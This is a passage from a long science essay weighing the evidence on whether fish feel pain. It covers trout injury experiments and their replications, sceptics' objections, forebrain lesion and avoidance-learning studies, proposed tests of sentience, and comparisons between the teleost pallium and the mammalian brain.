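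Morphine made the injured trout more wary, raising the time they spent well away from the tower from 20 to 44 per cent. It made the uninjured trout less wary, cutting their time away from 77 to 58 per cent, so a general reduction in wariness can't explain the change in the injured fish. The simplest explanation is that morphine reduced whatever the acid was doing to them, which allowed them to respond to the tower.

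The result is probably less certain than the published p-values suggest, because Sneddon and colleagues analysed five presentations to each of five fish as 25 separate observations. Five measurements of one trout provide less evidence than one measurement of each of five trout.

They also offer explanations that do not involve pain. A trout's brain may be able to handle only one thing at a time. The injured fish may already have been breathing as fast as they could, which would explain why their breathing did not speed up further when the tower appeared. A sceptic could add that an acid injection may make a fish generally unwell. None of this shows that the injury went unfelt, but it is easy to imagine a brain that gives injury signals priority over everything else without producing any feeling, just as a pager can interrupt a doctor without feeling distress.

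Sneddon's group later replaced the Duplo towers with a more natural threat, an extract of trout skin that warns other trout of a predator. Trout injected with acid again failed to take the usual precautions. Rose and colleagues object that acid leaking from the lips could reach the nearby nostrils and interfere with the fish's sense of smell. This is a good objection to the predator experiment, but it does not apply to the towers because the trout could see them.

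### Attempts to repeat the results

In 2008 Newby and Stevens repeated the acid injections in rainbow trout, matching the original tank size, fish size, temperature and food. They restrained the fish instead of using an anaesthetic. According to Rose and colleagues, one of whom is Stevens, some of the trout briefly lost their balance. All of them ate at the first opportunity, 15 minutes after the injection, and none rocked or rubbed. Their breathing sped up about as much as in Sneddon's trout.

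Sneddon replied that she had used 0.1 per cent acid in the original study, whereas Newby and Stevens had used 2 and 5 per cent. She argued that the strongest solution would have destroyed the nerve endings it was supposed to stimulate. Rose and colleagues answered that she had also used 2 per cent acid in trout, and that her group had used 5 and 10 per cent in carp. Their reply is convincing for the 2 per cent solution, because the trout in the Duplo experiment did rock and rub at that strength. It is less convincing for 5 and 10 per cent, because the carp rarely rubbed either, as one would expect if strong acid kills the nerve endings.

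The other important difference is the anaesthetic, which Rose and colleagues think distorted the original results. But restraint may have distorted the replication, in which the fish were held still and injected while awake. Fear and stress reduce reactions to injury in many animals, and this procedure was presumably more frightening than being injected while unconscious. However, stressed fish usually stop eating, and the fish in the replication ate straight away.

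Tests on other fish have not settled the matter:

- **Carp and zebrafish.** Reilly and Quinn (2008), in *Behavioural Analysis of a Nociceptive Event in Fish*, compared carp, zebrafish and trout because mammals differ in how they react to injury and fish might too. Two of five carp rubbed their lips after the acid, and the researchers described carp as "incredibly robust". Sneddon reports that breathing rose sharply in zebrafish.
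- **Goldfish.** Newby and colleagues (2009) injected 0.7 per cent acid into the cheek. Every fish began brushing against the tank wall and continued for more than an hour, and morphine in the water altered how much they did it. They started moving as soon as the acid went in, so they were evidently awake.
- **Winter flounder.** Newby's group saw no rubbing after acid injections.
- **Atlantic cod.** Eckroth and colleagues (2014) injected acid or capsaicin, the irritant in chillies, into the lips of some cod and pierced the lips of others with a fishing hook. Breathing rose in every group, but no more than after salt water. The cod with hooks shook their heads in short bursts and otherwise behaved normally.
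- **Rainbow trout again.** When Mettam and colleagues (2011) tested three painkillers, acid delayed feeding beyond the normal range in only two of five trout, and they did not mention rocking or rubbing at all.

The goldfish results matter because sceptics cite other results from the same laboratory. The results show that a fish can rub an injured area even when it has not just woken from an anaesthetic. But no sign of injury appears in every species, and some do not appear reliably in trout. The most reliable effect in trout is faster breathing, which is also the easiest to explain without pain.

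In her 2015 review of pain in aquatic animals, Sneddon cites her own morphine study as evidence that injured fish swim less, but that study found no change in swimming.

Diggles, Arlinghaus and colleagues (2024) widened the sceptical case in *Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain in Fishes and Aquatic Invertebrates*. They give ten reasons for doubt and argue that welfare rules should depend on validated, measurable signs of a fish's condition, not on claims about what it feels. Rose, Key and Stevens co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent check on their earlier criticisms. Much of the evidence for pain in trout likewise comes from Sneddon and her collaborators. Larger experiments that both camps design together, with measures agreed in advance, would be more useful than another review from either side.

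### Key's objections from painkillers, cortisol and fins

Key accepts that morphine can reduce a fish's reactions but denies that this shows pain. If morphine stops an injury signal in the spinal cord, every reaction that depends on it will weaken, whether or not the animal would have felt anything. He thinks the effect could involve pain only if the drug acted in the telencephalon, on behaviour that was not a reflex, in an animal with the necessary circuits.

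He is right that injecting morphine into a muscle cannot show where the drug acts. Fish have opioid receptors in the telencephalon, the thalamus, the optic tectum and the cerebellum, so the location of the receptors does not settle the question either. A better test would be to inject tiny amounts into one part of the brain at a time, as researchers have done in rats. But the uncertainty about where morphine acts also means that the result is not evidence against pain. A drug can prevent pain without acting in the brain, as a dentist's injection does by stopping the signal before it gets there.

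Key also objects to using cortisol, a vertebrate stress hormone, as a measure of suffering. He argues that if it were one, worse injuries should produce more cortisol, and he cites experiments in which they did not. In others he cites, fish exposed to several stresses at once produced less cortisol than expected. Sneddon reports that cortisol rose in injured trout and tilapia, but Mettam and colleagues found no rise after acid injections, which they attributed to their small samples. Cortisol is evidently a bad measure of pain in fish.

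This conclusion also weakens one of Rose and colleagues' arguments. They reason that sustained pain should have triggered a hormonal stress response in Sneddon's trout and made them swim more, and conclude from the trout's normal swimming that they were probably not in pain. If the hormonal response to injury is as erratic as Key believes, neither its presence nor its apparent absence is good evidence about whether a fish is in pain.

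Finally, Key notes that fins are among the parts of a fish most sensitive to noxious stimuli, and that pain is supposed to make animals protect an injury while it heals. Yet fish that have lost part or all of the tail fin can keep swimming against a current. Fish with fin rot, a bacterial disease that can eat away most of the tail, swim and eat like healthy fish.

Surgery provides plenty of similar evidence. Rose and colleagues describe goldfish that ate normally 15 minutes after surgeons opened their skulls, and smallmouth bass that went back to guarding their nests within minutes of release after researchers implanted radio transmitters in them. In the Columbia River basin, researchers tag tens of thousands of young salmon a year and use their survival to estimate how many fish the dams kill, assuming that tagged fish behave normally.

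Such findings fit the idea that fish have sharp pain and little of the slow, lingering kind, as their shortage of C fibres suggests. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that fish suffer as a person would after the same operation. But some fish do change their behaviour after an operation. Koi carp that had abdominal surgery were less active, stayed lower in the water and ate less eagerly. Koi that also received butorphanol, an opioid painkiller, did not show these changes. Roques and colleagues (2010) found that carp and tilapia swam differently after a clip to the tail fin.

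Swimming against a current is also an odd test of whether a fish is protecting its tail, because the fish must use its tail, even if it hurts, to avoid being swept away. Rose and colleagues themselves warn against reading too much into the absence of a reaction, since fighting elk and elephant seals often show no sign of their injuries, and soldiers and athletes may not report pain from severe ones. By the same reasoning, a bass that behaves normally on its nest may still be in pain.

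### More than a reflex

Sneddon and colleagues set out four conditions for pain in an animal. It must have nociceptors like ours, injury must disturb its behaviour and physiology, it must learn to avoid the injury, and its reactions must be more than simple reflexes. They concluded that trout meet all four. For the third, they relied on evidence that other species of fish learn to avoid electric shocks.

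Rose and colleagues consider the fourth condition too vague to be useful. A knee jerk is a simple reflex, but vomiting is also a reflex and coordinates many muscles through several nerves. Decerebrate rats try to bite the syringe that injects them and lick the injection site. Sleepwalkers have driven cars. So unconscious behaviour can be complicated, prolonged and directed at an injury.

The evidence from the rats is less conclusive than it looks, because they still have a brainstem, where Devor thinks pain may arise. Sleepwalkers are a better example because they can tell us afterwards that they remember nothing, though they may still have felt something at the time.

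In the trout experiments, a weak acid injected into the lips changed how the fish breathed, when they ate and whether they avoided a strange object, and one drug reversed most of these changes. The reflex that pulls a leg away from a pinprick after a spinal injury has no comparable range of effects. The injury signal must therefore reach parts of the trout's nervous system that control several kinds of behaviour, even if Newby and Stevens are right that the effect on feeding depends on how the experimenter handles the fish.

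These measurements cannot establish whether the trout felt anything, and neither can more of the same kind. But the same is true of rats. Allen points out that the effects in trout resemble those in mammals, and scientists largely agree that there is no adequate reason to deny that mammals feel pain. Sceptics differ on the comparison with rats. Rose and colleagues say that the usual laboratory tests on rodents also measure nociception. Key accepts that there is better evidence of pain in rats, such as their learning to escape before they are hurt, but says that fish learn to avoid shocks by reflex. His argument depends on what fish can learn and which parts of the brain they need to learn it.

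## Goldfish without a forebrain and fish that weigh harm against other goals

Key bases the claim that fish learn to avoid shocks by reflex on experiments that go back to the 1960s. Researchers trained fish to escape electric shocks, removed all or part of the forebrain from some of them, and recorded which abilities the fish kept. Key concludes that fish can avoid harm without feeling it, but other biologists conclude from much the same experiments that a fish can dread a shock it has not yet received.

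### The two-chamber tank

In the usual set-up, a partition with a hole in it divides a tank in half. A light or sound comes on, and a shock follows in the half where the fish is swimming. The fish can end the shock by swimming through the hole, which researchers call escape. With training, most fish start to leave at the signal, before the shock begins, which researchers call avoidance.

Yue, Moccia and Duncan (2004) describe avoidance training as a mixture of two kinds of learning. The animal learns by trial and error that a certain action ends something unpleasant, and it also learns that a neutral signal comes just before it. According to two-factor theory, which *Non-mammalian models in behavioral neuroscience* discusses alongside work on goldfish, the animal first learns that the signal predicts the shock and then learns what to do about it. So if a fish with brain damage stops avoiding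 the shock, it may no longer expect the shock, or it may still expect it but fail to act in time.

### Fish without a telencephalon

A surgeon can remove a goldfish's telencephalon by suction through an opening in the skull, leaving the thalamus, midbrain, cerebellum and brainstem in place. According to Key, fish without a forebrain flee a small net as nimbly as other fish. Once a shock begins, they also take about as long as other fish to escape it.

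Fish without a forebrain are much worse at avoiding shocks than fish with one. *Function of forebrain and cerebellum in learning in the teleost Tilapia heudelotii* (1969) reports four experiments on tilapia. Some control fish had a sham operation, and others lost only their olfactory bulbs, to test whether losing the sense of smell could cause a deficit. The controls quickly learned to avoid the shock and kept avoiding it. Fish that lost the forebrain before training took much longer to learn. Even after long practice, they avoided fewer shocks than the controls, and their response times varied widely.

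The researchers trained other tilapia first and operated afterwards. Without their forebrains, these fish avoided few shocks, and they more often failed to escape as well. Escape therefore does not survive the operation fully intact. Some of the fish improved with practice, but none became as reliable as the controls, and a few got worse. In 1967 Hainsworth and colleagues described the loss of avoidance in goldfish as permanent, whereas Key emphasises that many fish without a forebrain learn to avoid shocks, only more slowly.

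A fish that no longer avoids shocks may still feel fear or pain. The tilapia did even worse when researchers removed the body of the cerebellum but not the forebrain. Some of these fish never avoided a shock, their escapes were slower and fewer, and practice did not help. If failing to avoid shocks meant that a fish had lost its fear, these results would link fear more strongly to the cerebellum than to the forebrain.

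The deficit also affects learning about food. In another experiment, goldfish without a telencephalon swam down a runway for food pellets once a day. They were slower than intact goldfish in the early trials but had caught up by the end of 32 days. These results are consistent with the tilapia researchers' conclusion that the forebrain "acts as a facilitator" for behaviour that other parts of the brain organise.

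### Medial and lateral pallium

Removing the whole telencephalon destroys several regions that may do different jobs. Portavella, Torres and Salas (2004), in *Avoidance Response in Goldfish*, tested whether goldfish that had already learned to avoid a shock would still avoid it after surgery. The surgery removed either the medial pallium, which many anatomists compare with the mammalian amygdala, or the lateral pallium, which they compare with the hippocampus.

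In one experiment the light overlapped with the shock, and in the other a gap separated them, so the goldfish had to keep track of time. Losing the medial pallium made goldfish worse at both tasks, while losing the lateral pallium affected only the one with the gap. Portavella and colleagues concluded that goldfish have an emotional memory system in the medial pallium and a separate system for space and time in the lateral pallium. Portavella and Vargas (2005), in *Emotional and spatial learning in goldfish is dependent on different telencephalic pallial systems*, made a similar distinction between avoidance and spatial learning.

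Later work suggests that the division is less clear-cut. In *Lateral and medial telencephalic pallium lesions impair spatial memory* (2023), damage to the lateral pallium impaired goldfish on one of two navigation tasks, and damage to the medial pallium impaired them on both. The medial pallium also responds to more than threats. It becomes more active in zebrafish that have come to prefer a place because of amphetamine, according to the review *Integrated Behavioral, Genetic and Brain Circuit Visualization Methods to Unravel Functional Anatomy*.

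Genetic methods allow a more precise test than surgery. *Identification of a neuronal population in the telencephalon essential for fear conditioning* describes zebrafish in which a toxin silenced one group of nerve cells in the telencephalon. The fish had five sessions of 20 trials in one day. Ordinary zebrafish avoided the shock in more than 60 per cent of trials after the second session, and the altered fish did much worse. Both groups sped up within a tenth of a second when the light came on, so the altered fish could still see and swim. The silenced cells are therefore needed for learning to avoid the shock.

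### Learning across a gap

Shriver's argument lacked evidence that fish can learn when there is a pause between the signal and the event. In the version of the task with this pause, goldfish evidently can learn, and Atlantic cod can too.

Allen considers this kind of learning better evidence of consciousness than simpler conditioning. He notes that in Clark and Squire's study of human volunteers, those who failed to learn across the pause were exactly those who could not describe the link afterwards. He thinks felt experience is useful because it gives an animal a record of how things seemed, which it can use to correct mistakes and combine information that arrived at different times.

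In fish, as in mammals, the ability to link events separated by a short gap seems to depend on a particular part of the brain. *Trace classical conditioning impairment after lesion of the lateral part* reports that goldfish with damage to part of the lateral pallium have trouble with this kind of learning. But the similarity may only mean that fish and mammals use a related structure to bridge a few seconds. It doesn't show that bridging the gap requires awareness.

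### Key's reflex and the rival account of fear

Key argues that circuits below the forebrain produce the escape, since fish without a forebrain still escape. In his account, the forebrain helps fish connect the light with the shock, after which the light sets off the same escape earlier. The fish "reflexively associate the stimulus with the shock", he writes, and no step requires them to feel anything. He adds that the two-chamber task reveals more about how fish learn than about pain.

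Some evidence suggests that the task overstates what goldfish learn. In *Goldfish Avoidance Acquisition*, one group of goldfish saw the light but never received a shock, and they too crossed to the other side when it came on, more and more often over several days. Part of what looks like avoidance may therefore be a reaction to light, but not all of it, because tilapia also learned the task when the signal was a sound. In 2003, Portavella and colleagues compared trained goldfish with partners that received the same shocks whatever they did, and the results suggest that the consequences of crossing do affect goldfish behavior.

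The role Key gives to the forebrain is the bigger problem for his argument. If a light regularly comes before a shock, a goldfish's heart begins to slow when the light appears. *Effects of local anesthesia of the cerebellum on classical fear conditioning* notes that goldfish still learn this after losing the entire telencephalon. They can therefore connect the light with the shock, though Key thought they needed the forebrain to do this well. They mostly lose the ability to use the connection to get away in time.

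According to the same source, a common explanation is that goldfish without a medial pallium fail to acquire the fear that would have driven them to leave. This is hard to reconcile with the slowing of the heart, which researchers use as a sign of fear in goldfish. Either some fear survives without a telencephalon, or a goldfish's heart can slow at a warning signal without any fear. The experiments do not show which is true, but if the second is, researchers would lose one of their main measures of fear.

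Rey Planellas, Saraiva and colleagues (2026), in *Fish welfare in a changing world*, defend the reading that Key rejects. They note that after training, the light produces a response much like the response to the shock. They infer that the fish expects a painful experience and so must have had one before. They add that this ability depends on the medial pallium, as similar abilities in mammals depend on the amygdala and related areas, and so goes far beyond a spinal or brainstem reflex. Cosme Salas, who worked on the 2004 goldfish study, is one of the review's 17 co-authors.

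Their argument shows that the behaviour is not a reflex, if a reflex is a fixed response to a fixed stimulus. A fish that leaves when a light comes on, because a shock followed that light yesterday, is responding more flexibly. But a brain can predict a shock without predicting any feeling. In 1995 Antoine Bechara and colleagues paired certain colours with a loud horn and measured how much people's hands sweated. A patient with damage to the hippocampus began to sweat at the right colours but could not say which ones came before the horn. A patient with damage to the amygdala could name the colours but did not sweat. So the human body can prepare for something unpleasant without conscious knowledge of what predicts it.

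The comparison with the amygdala is also of limited use for the question of pain, because Roger, who found ice-cold water so painful, has no amygdala. If the medial pallium works like an amygdala, a goldfish without a medial pallium might be unable to learn fear but still feel pain from every shock. The lesion studies are therefore better evidence about learned fear than about pain.

Key treats rats and fish inconsistently. He uses the loss of avoidance in decerebrate rats to support the view that normal rats feel pain, but when fish lose much of the same ability along with their telencephalon, he does not count this as evidence that normal fish feel pain. He has some reason to distinguish them, since a rat can learn to press a lever that ends a shock, while a fish in a two-chamber tank only has to swim away. Removing a fish's telencephalon also leaves its thalamus connected to the brainstem,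 whereas decerebration disconnects the rat's, which could explain why many of the fish still learn and the rats do not.

### Goldfish that feed in spite of shocks

Experimenters can learn little about how bad a harm is for a fish if the fish always flees, but they can learn more by making it choose between avoiding the harm and getting something it wants. Such choices are a common way to measure how unpleasant something is for mammals.

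In a 2008 study in *Applied Animal Behaviour Science*, Millsopp and Laming tested whether goldfish weigh avoiding shocks against feeding. They trained the fish to feed in one part of a tank, then shocked them on the flank there. When the shocks were stronger, the fish made fewer attempts to feed and spent less time in the area. Fish deprived of food for longer made more attempts and fed for longer. These hungrier fish also darted away more often as they entered the area, which suggests that they had not stopped reacting to the shock.

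Minnows also trade off food against danger. In *A risk-balancing trade off between foraging rewards and predation hazard*, when two feeding patches offered the same amount of food, minnows avoided the one where a model diving bird had attacked. When the dangerous patch offered more, they fed there. No injury was involved, so the result concerns risk in general, but it shows that goldfish in shock experiments are not the only fish that weigh food against harm.

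Allen's account of Michel Cabanac's work explains why some scientists find trade-offs so important. Cabanac thinks that conscious animals bring together information from different senses in a "single mental space", where pleasure and displeasure serve as a common scale. An animal can then compare how bad hunger and pain are, even though they feel very different. On this view, the goldfish seem conscious, although Cabanac himself does not count fish as conscious animals.

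A common currency need not consist of feelings, however. One circuit could push a goldfish towards food, more strongly when it is hungrier, and another could push it away from where it was shocked, more strongly after a worse shock. If the fish moved in whichever direction had the stronger push, it would behave as Millsopp and Laming's goldfish did. Experimenters could test this explanation by checking whether goldfish can weigh up combinations they have never met, such as a familiar shock against a new kind of reward in a new place. Two circuits with fixed responses would have trouble with these, but a more elaborate system without feelings might not.

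### Zebrafish that go to a painkiller

Sneddon tested whether zebrafish will give something up to get relief. Zebrafish prefer a chamber with gravel, plants and a view of other fish to a bare one. Sneddon injected some with acid and others with salt water, and both groups kept this preference until she dissolved a painkiller in the water of the bare chamber. The fish injected with acid then spent more of their time there. Those injected with salt water still preferred the furnished chamber, which shows that healthy fish do not simply like the drug.

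If it holds up, this is probably the most telling behavioural experiment in the dispute. A fish entering a place it would otherwise avoid is much harder to explain as a reaction to the injury itself than a fish rubbing its lip or breathing faster. But Sneddon's accounts of the experiment are short passages in review articles, without the methods and data a research paper would give. Other scientists cite it often, and it needs a proper replication before anyone relies on it so heavily.

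Even if the result were replicated, an injured fish could end up in the drugged water by following a simple rule, such as moving on whenever its injury signals are strong and staying put when they fade. Woodlice gather in damp places in a similar way, by walking more when the air is dry. A better design would give injured fish the drug in one chamber and later let them choose between the chambers when neither contains it. To return to the chamber where it got relief, a fish would have to remember it. Fish can learn this way, as the zebrafish given amphetamine show. Rey Planellas and colleagues write that fish do form such preferences through pain relief, but warn that very few studies of fish pain have been replicated in other species or settings.

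Allen suggests a related experiment, based on how morphine affects mammals. An animal on a moderate dose may pull away from a mild shock but make no effort to avoid the place where it happens, as if it still noticed the shock but no longer minded. If morphine had this effect on fish, the experiment would separate detecting an injury from being bothered by it, which no experiment on trout lips has done.

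### What a spinal cord can learn

Learning does not by itself show that an animal can feel, because a spinal cord cut off from the brain can learn too. In 1998 James Grau and colleagues cut the spinal cords of rats high in the back, so that no signals from the hind legs could reach the brain. They then gave one hind leg a shock whenever it hung down far enough for the paw to touch a salt solution. Over about half an hour, the leg stayed up for longer and longer, so it received fewer shocks. Other rats received the same shocks regardless of where their leg was, and they learned nothing, so the first group did not raise their legs merely because shocks make muscles contract.

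By the standard of the two-chamber tank, the cord learned to avoid a shock. Few people believe that it felt anything, and the rat's brain certainly had no access to the leg. Allen, who has written with Grau about these experiments, cautions that the cord's learning is less sophisticated than what he calls full operant conditioning, in which an animal learns to reach a goal and can switch to a different movement if the usual one stops working. The cord has only one way to avoid the shock, whereas an animal that has learned to press a lever with its left paw will use the right if something blocks the left.

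Experiments so far have done little to show whether fish learn to pursue a flexible goal or only shift a reflex to an earlier signal. Frightened fish swim away anyway, so a task that rewards swimming away cannot distinguish the two. A more informative experiment would require fish to do something that does not come naturally, such as swimming towards the warning light or pressing a paddle, and then block the usual route to see whether they find another.

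### Mason and Lavery's list

In 2022 Georgia Mason and Michelle Lavery, of the University of Guelph in Canada, turned examples like the spinal cord into a general test of the evidence. Their paper, *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, discusses four kinds of subject that they consider unfeeling, which they call S.P.U.D. subjects:

- spinal cords disconnected from a brain
- plants, protozoa and other organisms without a nervous system
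- unaware humans
- decerebrate mammals and birds

If any of these can do something, they argue, then a fish that does the same has not given us good evidence of feeling.

Much of the usual evidence for fish pain fails this test because S.P.U.D. subjects respond in the same ways. They move towards some things and away from others, show what look like emotional reactions, and learn that one event predicts another, sometimes when there is a gap in time between the two. Some learn simple actions that bring rewards. Their reactions can also change with hunger or painkillers. Decerebrate rats, for example, stop swallowing food once they are full. Mason and Lavery therefore call many popular measures "red herrings", and remain undecided about whether fish are sentient.

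Their standard depends on the subjects being unfeeling. That is easy to accept for a plant, but not for a decerebrate rat if Devor and Merker are right about the brainstem. The spinal cord is a more secure example, though the evidence is patients' reports that they feel nothing, and those reports come from a brain that gets no signals from the cord.

Judging the measures one at a time is also questionable. A spinal cord can learn to hold up a leg, and a decerebrate rat can stop eating when full, but neither has learned to avoid a place, given up a meal because of a shock, and gone somewhere unpleasant to get a drug. Fish appear to do all of these, across different species. Mason and Lavery could reply that several weak indicators don't add up to a strong one, which is true if the same explanation that doesn't involve feeling accounts for each. But the explanations differ from case to case,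 and a system without feeling that needed all of them at once would be much more complicated than any subject on their list.

### The tests they propose instead

Mason and Lavery think that some kinds of working memory, more demanding forms of operant conditioning, and higher cognition are better candidates for tests of feeling. They want researchers to try these tests on humans first, because people can say whether they were aware of a stimulus. If volunteers can do a task with stimuli they never consciously notice, a fish's success at that task is not evidence that it feels.

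They also propose tests in which an animal reports its own state. Researchers have trained rats to press one lever for food after receiving a drug that makes people anxious, and another lever after an injection of salt water. They then expose a rat, without the drug, to something frightening, such as a cat. If it presses the lever it learned to use after the drug, it is treating its present state as similar to the one the drug produced. Pressing a particular lever is not a natural response to fear, so the choice cannot be a fearful reflex.

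A version for trout might teach them to press one paddle after an acid injection and a different one after salt water. Researchers could then clip a fin and see which paddle the fish chooses. If it chooses the acid paddle, the two injuries share something the trout can detect, even though they affect different parts of the body. The fish might, however, be responding to its own faster breathing, which need not involve pain. Researchers could test this by speeding up the breathing of uninjured trout, for example by lowering the oxygen in the water, and seeing whether they also choose the acid paddle. If they do not, and if a painkiller stops injured trout from choosing it, faster breathing does not explain the choice.

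Other recent experiments on fish have come closer to testing self-awareness than pain. In 2023 Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish, can recognise themselves in photographs. After getting used to a mirror, the wrasse attacked photographs of strangers but not of themselves. When they saw a photograph of themselves with a mark on the throat, some scraped their own throats. Mason and Lavery had already noted that the usual mirror tests concern what an animal perceives, not whether anything feels good or bad to it. They suggest adding something the animal would care about to such tests.

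Researchers have also developed tests of whether a fish in a bad state expects worse outcomes. In a typical version, the fish learns that a signal in one position means food and that a signal in another position means something unpleasant or no food. The experimenters then put the signal halfway between the two and record how readily the fish approaches. Anxious people tend to interpret ambiguous information pessimistically, and several mammals do something similar after bad treatment. If injured fish approached the halfway signal more slowly than healthy fish, and a painkiller removed the difference, that would show that the injury affects how they judge something unrelated to the wound. Sickness or a loss of appetite could also slow the fish, so they would still have to approach the signal in the food position as quickly as before.

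## The fish pallium and its counterparts in mammals

Goldfish with damage to the medial pallium have some of the same difficulties as mammals with damage to the amygdala, and goldfish with damage to the lateral pallium have some of the same difficulties as mammals with damage to the hippocampus. Most anatomists accept that fish have a counterpart of each. They disagree much more about whether fish have a counterpart of the neocortex. The argument that fish feel no pain requires that they have neither a neocortex nor anything else that performs the same function.

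The fish pallium is hard to compare with a mammal's because it folds in the opposite direction as it grows. Its parts are therefore not where someone who knows only mammals would expect them.

### How the fish forebrain folds outwards

In every vertebrate embryo, the brain begins as a fluid-filled tube. The telencephalon forms near the front, and the pallium grows from the upper part of its two side walls. In a mammal, each wall produces structures in a fixed order from top to bottom. The hippocampus comes from the top edge, next to the midline, followed by the neocortex, the olfactory cortex (which processes smell), and part of the amygdala. The subpallium, the bottom part of the telencephalon, lies below them.

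A mammal's side walls balloon outwards while their top edges stay close together. Each wall ends up wrapped around its own chamber of fluid, with the hippocampus on the inner side. In a teleost the walls develop differently, through a process called eversion:

1. The walls thicken, but the roof joining their top edges remains a thin membrane.
2. The top edges move apart, and the membrane stretches to cover the gap.
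3. The walls curl outwards, so the surface that used to face inwards now faces upwards.
4. The fluid ends up as a layer on top of the brain, beneath the membrane, instead of inside each hemisphere.

The result is roughly like a book that stood on its spine and then fell open. The spine is the subpallium and the covers are the side walls. The edges that were at the top are now far apart, and the inside of each cover faces up.

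If eversion worked exactly like this, it would reverse the mammalian order, with the fish's counterpart of the hippocampus on the outer side, the counterpart of the amygdala near the midline, and any counterpart of the neocortex between them. The names are also confusing, because "medial pallium" refers to the part that becomes the hippocampus in mammals but, in goldfish, to the part that many anatomists compare with the amygdala.

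The zone that receives signals from the nose does not fit this simple picture, which would place it between the counterparts of the amygdala and the neocortex. It is instead towards the back and outer side of the fish pallium, close to the supposed counterpart of the hippocampus. Some anatomists therefore think that only part of the wall folds outwards, a model called partial eversion. According to *Non-thalamic origin of zebrafish sensory nuclei implies convergent evolution of visual pathways* (Bloch, Hagio and colleagues, 2020), research on zebrafish embryos has also modified the classical account of the folding. Position alone is therefore a poor guide to which parts of the fish and mammalian pallium correspond.

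### The zones of the teleost pallium

Anatomists name the zones of the teleost pallium by their position in the adult brain. Each label begins with D, for the dorsal area of the telencephalon. Most signals from senses other than smell reach these zones through the preglomerular complex, a cluster of cells that relays them much as the thalamus does in mammals.

| Zone | Main connections | Known or likely functions | Proposed counterparts in mammals |
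|---|---|---|---|
| Medial (Dm) | Receives touch, sound and taste, and exchanges signals with the hypothalamus | Learned fear, motivation | Amygdala, parts of the neocortex |
| Lateral (Dl), upper part | Receives vision and, in some species, signals about water movement or electric fields | Probably combines the senses for finding the way | Neocortex, or the cortex next to the hippocampus |
| Lateral (Dl), lower part | Exchanges signals with neighbouring zones | Map-like navigation, linking events over time | Hippocampus |
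| Dorsal (Dd) | Less well known | Less well known | Neocortex |
| Central (Dc) | Sends signals out of the pallium, including to the optic tectum | Probably an output stage | Neocortex |
| Posterior (Dp) | Receives signals from the olfactory bulb | Smell | Olfactory cortex |

Several of these zones contain parts that do different things. Ocaña, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Sensory maps in the telencephalic pallium of goldfish*, divide the medial zone of the goldfish from front to back into four parts, Dm1 to Dm4, using grooves on the brain's surface and differences in cell size and packing. Other laboratories number the subdivisions of other species differently, so the same label does not always refer to the same tissue.

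### Counterparts of the hippocampus and the amygdala

The best-supported match is between the lower part of Dl and the hippocampus. This part of Dl lies where eversion would put the hippocampus's counterpart. The review *Spatial Cognition in Teleost Fish* notes that damage to the hippocampus makes mammals, birds and reptiles worse at tasks that require a mental map of their surroundings. Goldfish with damage to Dl have similar trouble. Rey Planellas and colleagues add that researchers have found place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location, in the zebrafish pallium. These cells are characteristic of the mammalian hippocampus.

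Gene expression, meaning which genes are active in a cell, provides a more independent test. Folding changes where a cell ends up, but its active genes may still indicate what kind of cell it is. Hegarty, Gruenhagen and colleagues (2024), in *Spatially resolved cell atlas of the teleost telencephalon*, studied a cichlid, a type of freshwater fish. They first used records of gene activity in 33,674 single cell nuclei from 38 fish, which showed the types of cell in the telencephalon but not their locations. They then placed thin brain slices from two males on slides covered with tiny spots that captured the products of active genes. Each spot mixed material from about nine cells, but its position showed where in the slice those cells had been. They combined the two data sets to estimate where each cell type was.

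They compared the result with similar data from mice, turtles, songbirds and axolotls, a kind of salamander. The last common ancestor of cichlids and mice lived roughly 350 to 450 million years ago, so the software had to allow for changes in the proteins that the genes encode. Cells at the bottom of the cichlid's Dl most resembled cells in CA3, a part of the mouse hippocampus. Cells slightly higher up resembled those of the subiculum, which connects the hippocampus with the cortex. Hegarty and colleagues report that researchers working on zebrafish and goldfish had also found the resemblance to the subiculum.

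There is less agreement about the upper part of Dl. In *Subdivisions of the adult zebrafish pallium based on molecular marker analysis*, Ganz, Brand and colleagues (2014) used six marker genes to match this region to part of the hippocampal formation (the hippocampus and its close neighbours). One of the markers was *prox1*, which is also active in the dentate gyrus, part of the mammalian hippocampus. Hegarty and colleagues found little *prox1* activity in the upper Dl of cichlids and no resemblance to the dentate gyrus. They used thousands of genes, so their result depends less on any single one, but the disagreement could also reflect a difference between zebrafish and cichlids.

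Researchers usually match Dm to the amygdala. Eversion would place the amygdala's counterpart near the midline, damage to Dm impairs learned fear, and Dm, like the amygdala, has extensive connections with the hypothalamus. Ganz and colleagues matched all of Dm to the amygdala, but Hegarty and colleagues matched only a lower part near the midline. Their match was indirect, because it relied on the cells' resemblance to those of a region in the turtle brain that earlier researchers had found to resemble the mammalian amygdala. Hegarty and colleagues also note that the experiments linking Dm with emotional learning mostly targeted this same part. The idea that all of Dm corresponds to the amygdala may therefore be a generalisation from one part of it.

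### The search for a counterpart of the neocortex

If only part of Dm matches the amygdala, the rest could match something else. Anatomists have made at least five proposals about the neocortex:

- Fish have no counterpart of it.
- The counterpart is Dd, which Key favours while acknowledging that the matter is controversial.
- It is Dc.
- It is the upper part of Dl.
- It is the parts of Dm and Dl that receive signals from the senses.

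Position does little to decide between them, since eversion predicts a counterpart somewhere between the amygdala and the hippocampus, and several candidates are there.

The gene expression evidence favours the upper part of Dl. Hegarty and colleagues found that some of its cells resembled cells from the mouse's retrosplenial and cingulate cortex. The retrosplenial cortex lies between the six-layered neocortex and the hippocampus and helps animals navigate. From top to bottom, cells in the cichlid's Dl resemble those of the retrosplenial cortex, then the subiculum, then CA3, the same order as in a mouse. Three resemblances in the same order are much less likely to be a coincidence than one.

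When Hegarty and colleagues compared whole regions instead of single cell types, however, the same part of Dl looked most like the mouse's visual cortex. It also resembled part of the dorsal ventricular ridge, a large structure in the pallium of turtles and other reptiles. The ridge shares many features with the mammalian neocortex, but it develops from a different part of the embryonic wall, the part that in mammals contributes to the amygdala. Cells can come to use similar genes because they do similar work, so similar gene expression does not by itself show common descent.

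The connections of Dm and Dl support comparing their sensory parts to the sensory areas of the neocortex, because both receive separate streams of signals from the eyes, ears, skin and mouth. The lesion evidence supports this comparison less well. Ocaña and colleagues cite experiments in which fish with damage to Dm or Dl could still tell stimuli apart, whereas people who lose the primary visual cortex become blind in the affected part of the visual field. They suggest that the visual part of Dl works more like the retrosplenial cortex, combining sight with other information about where the fish is.

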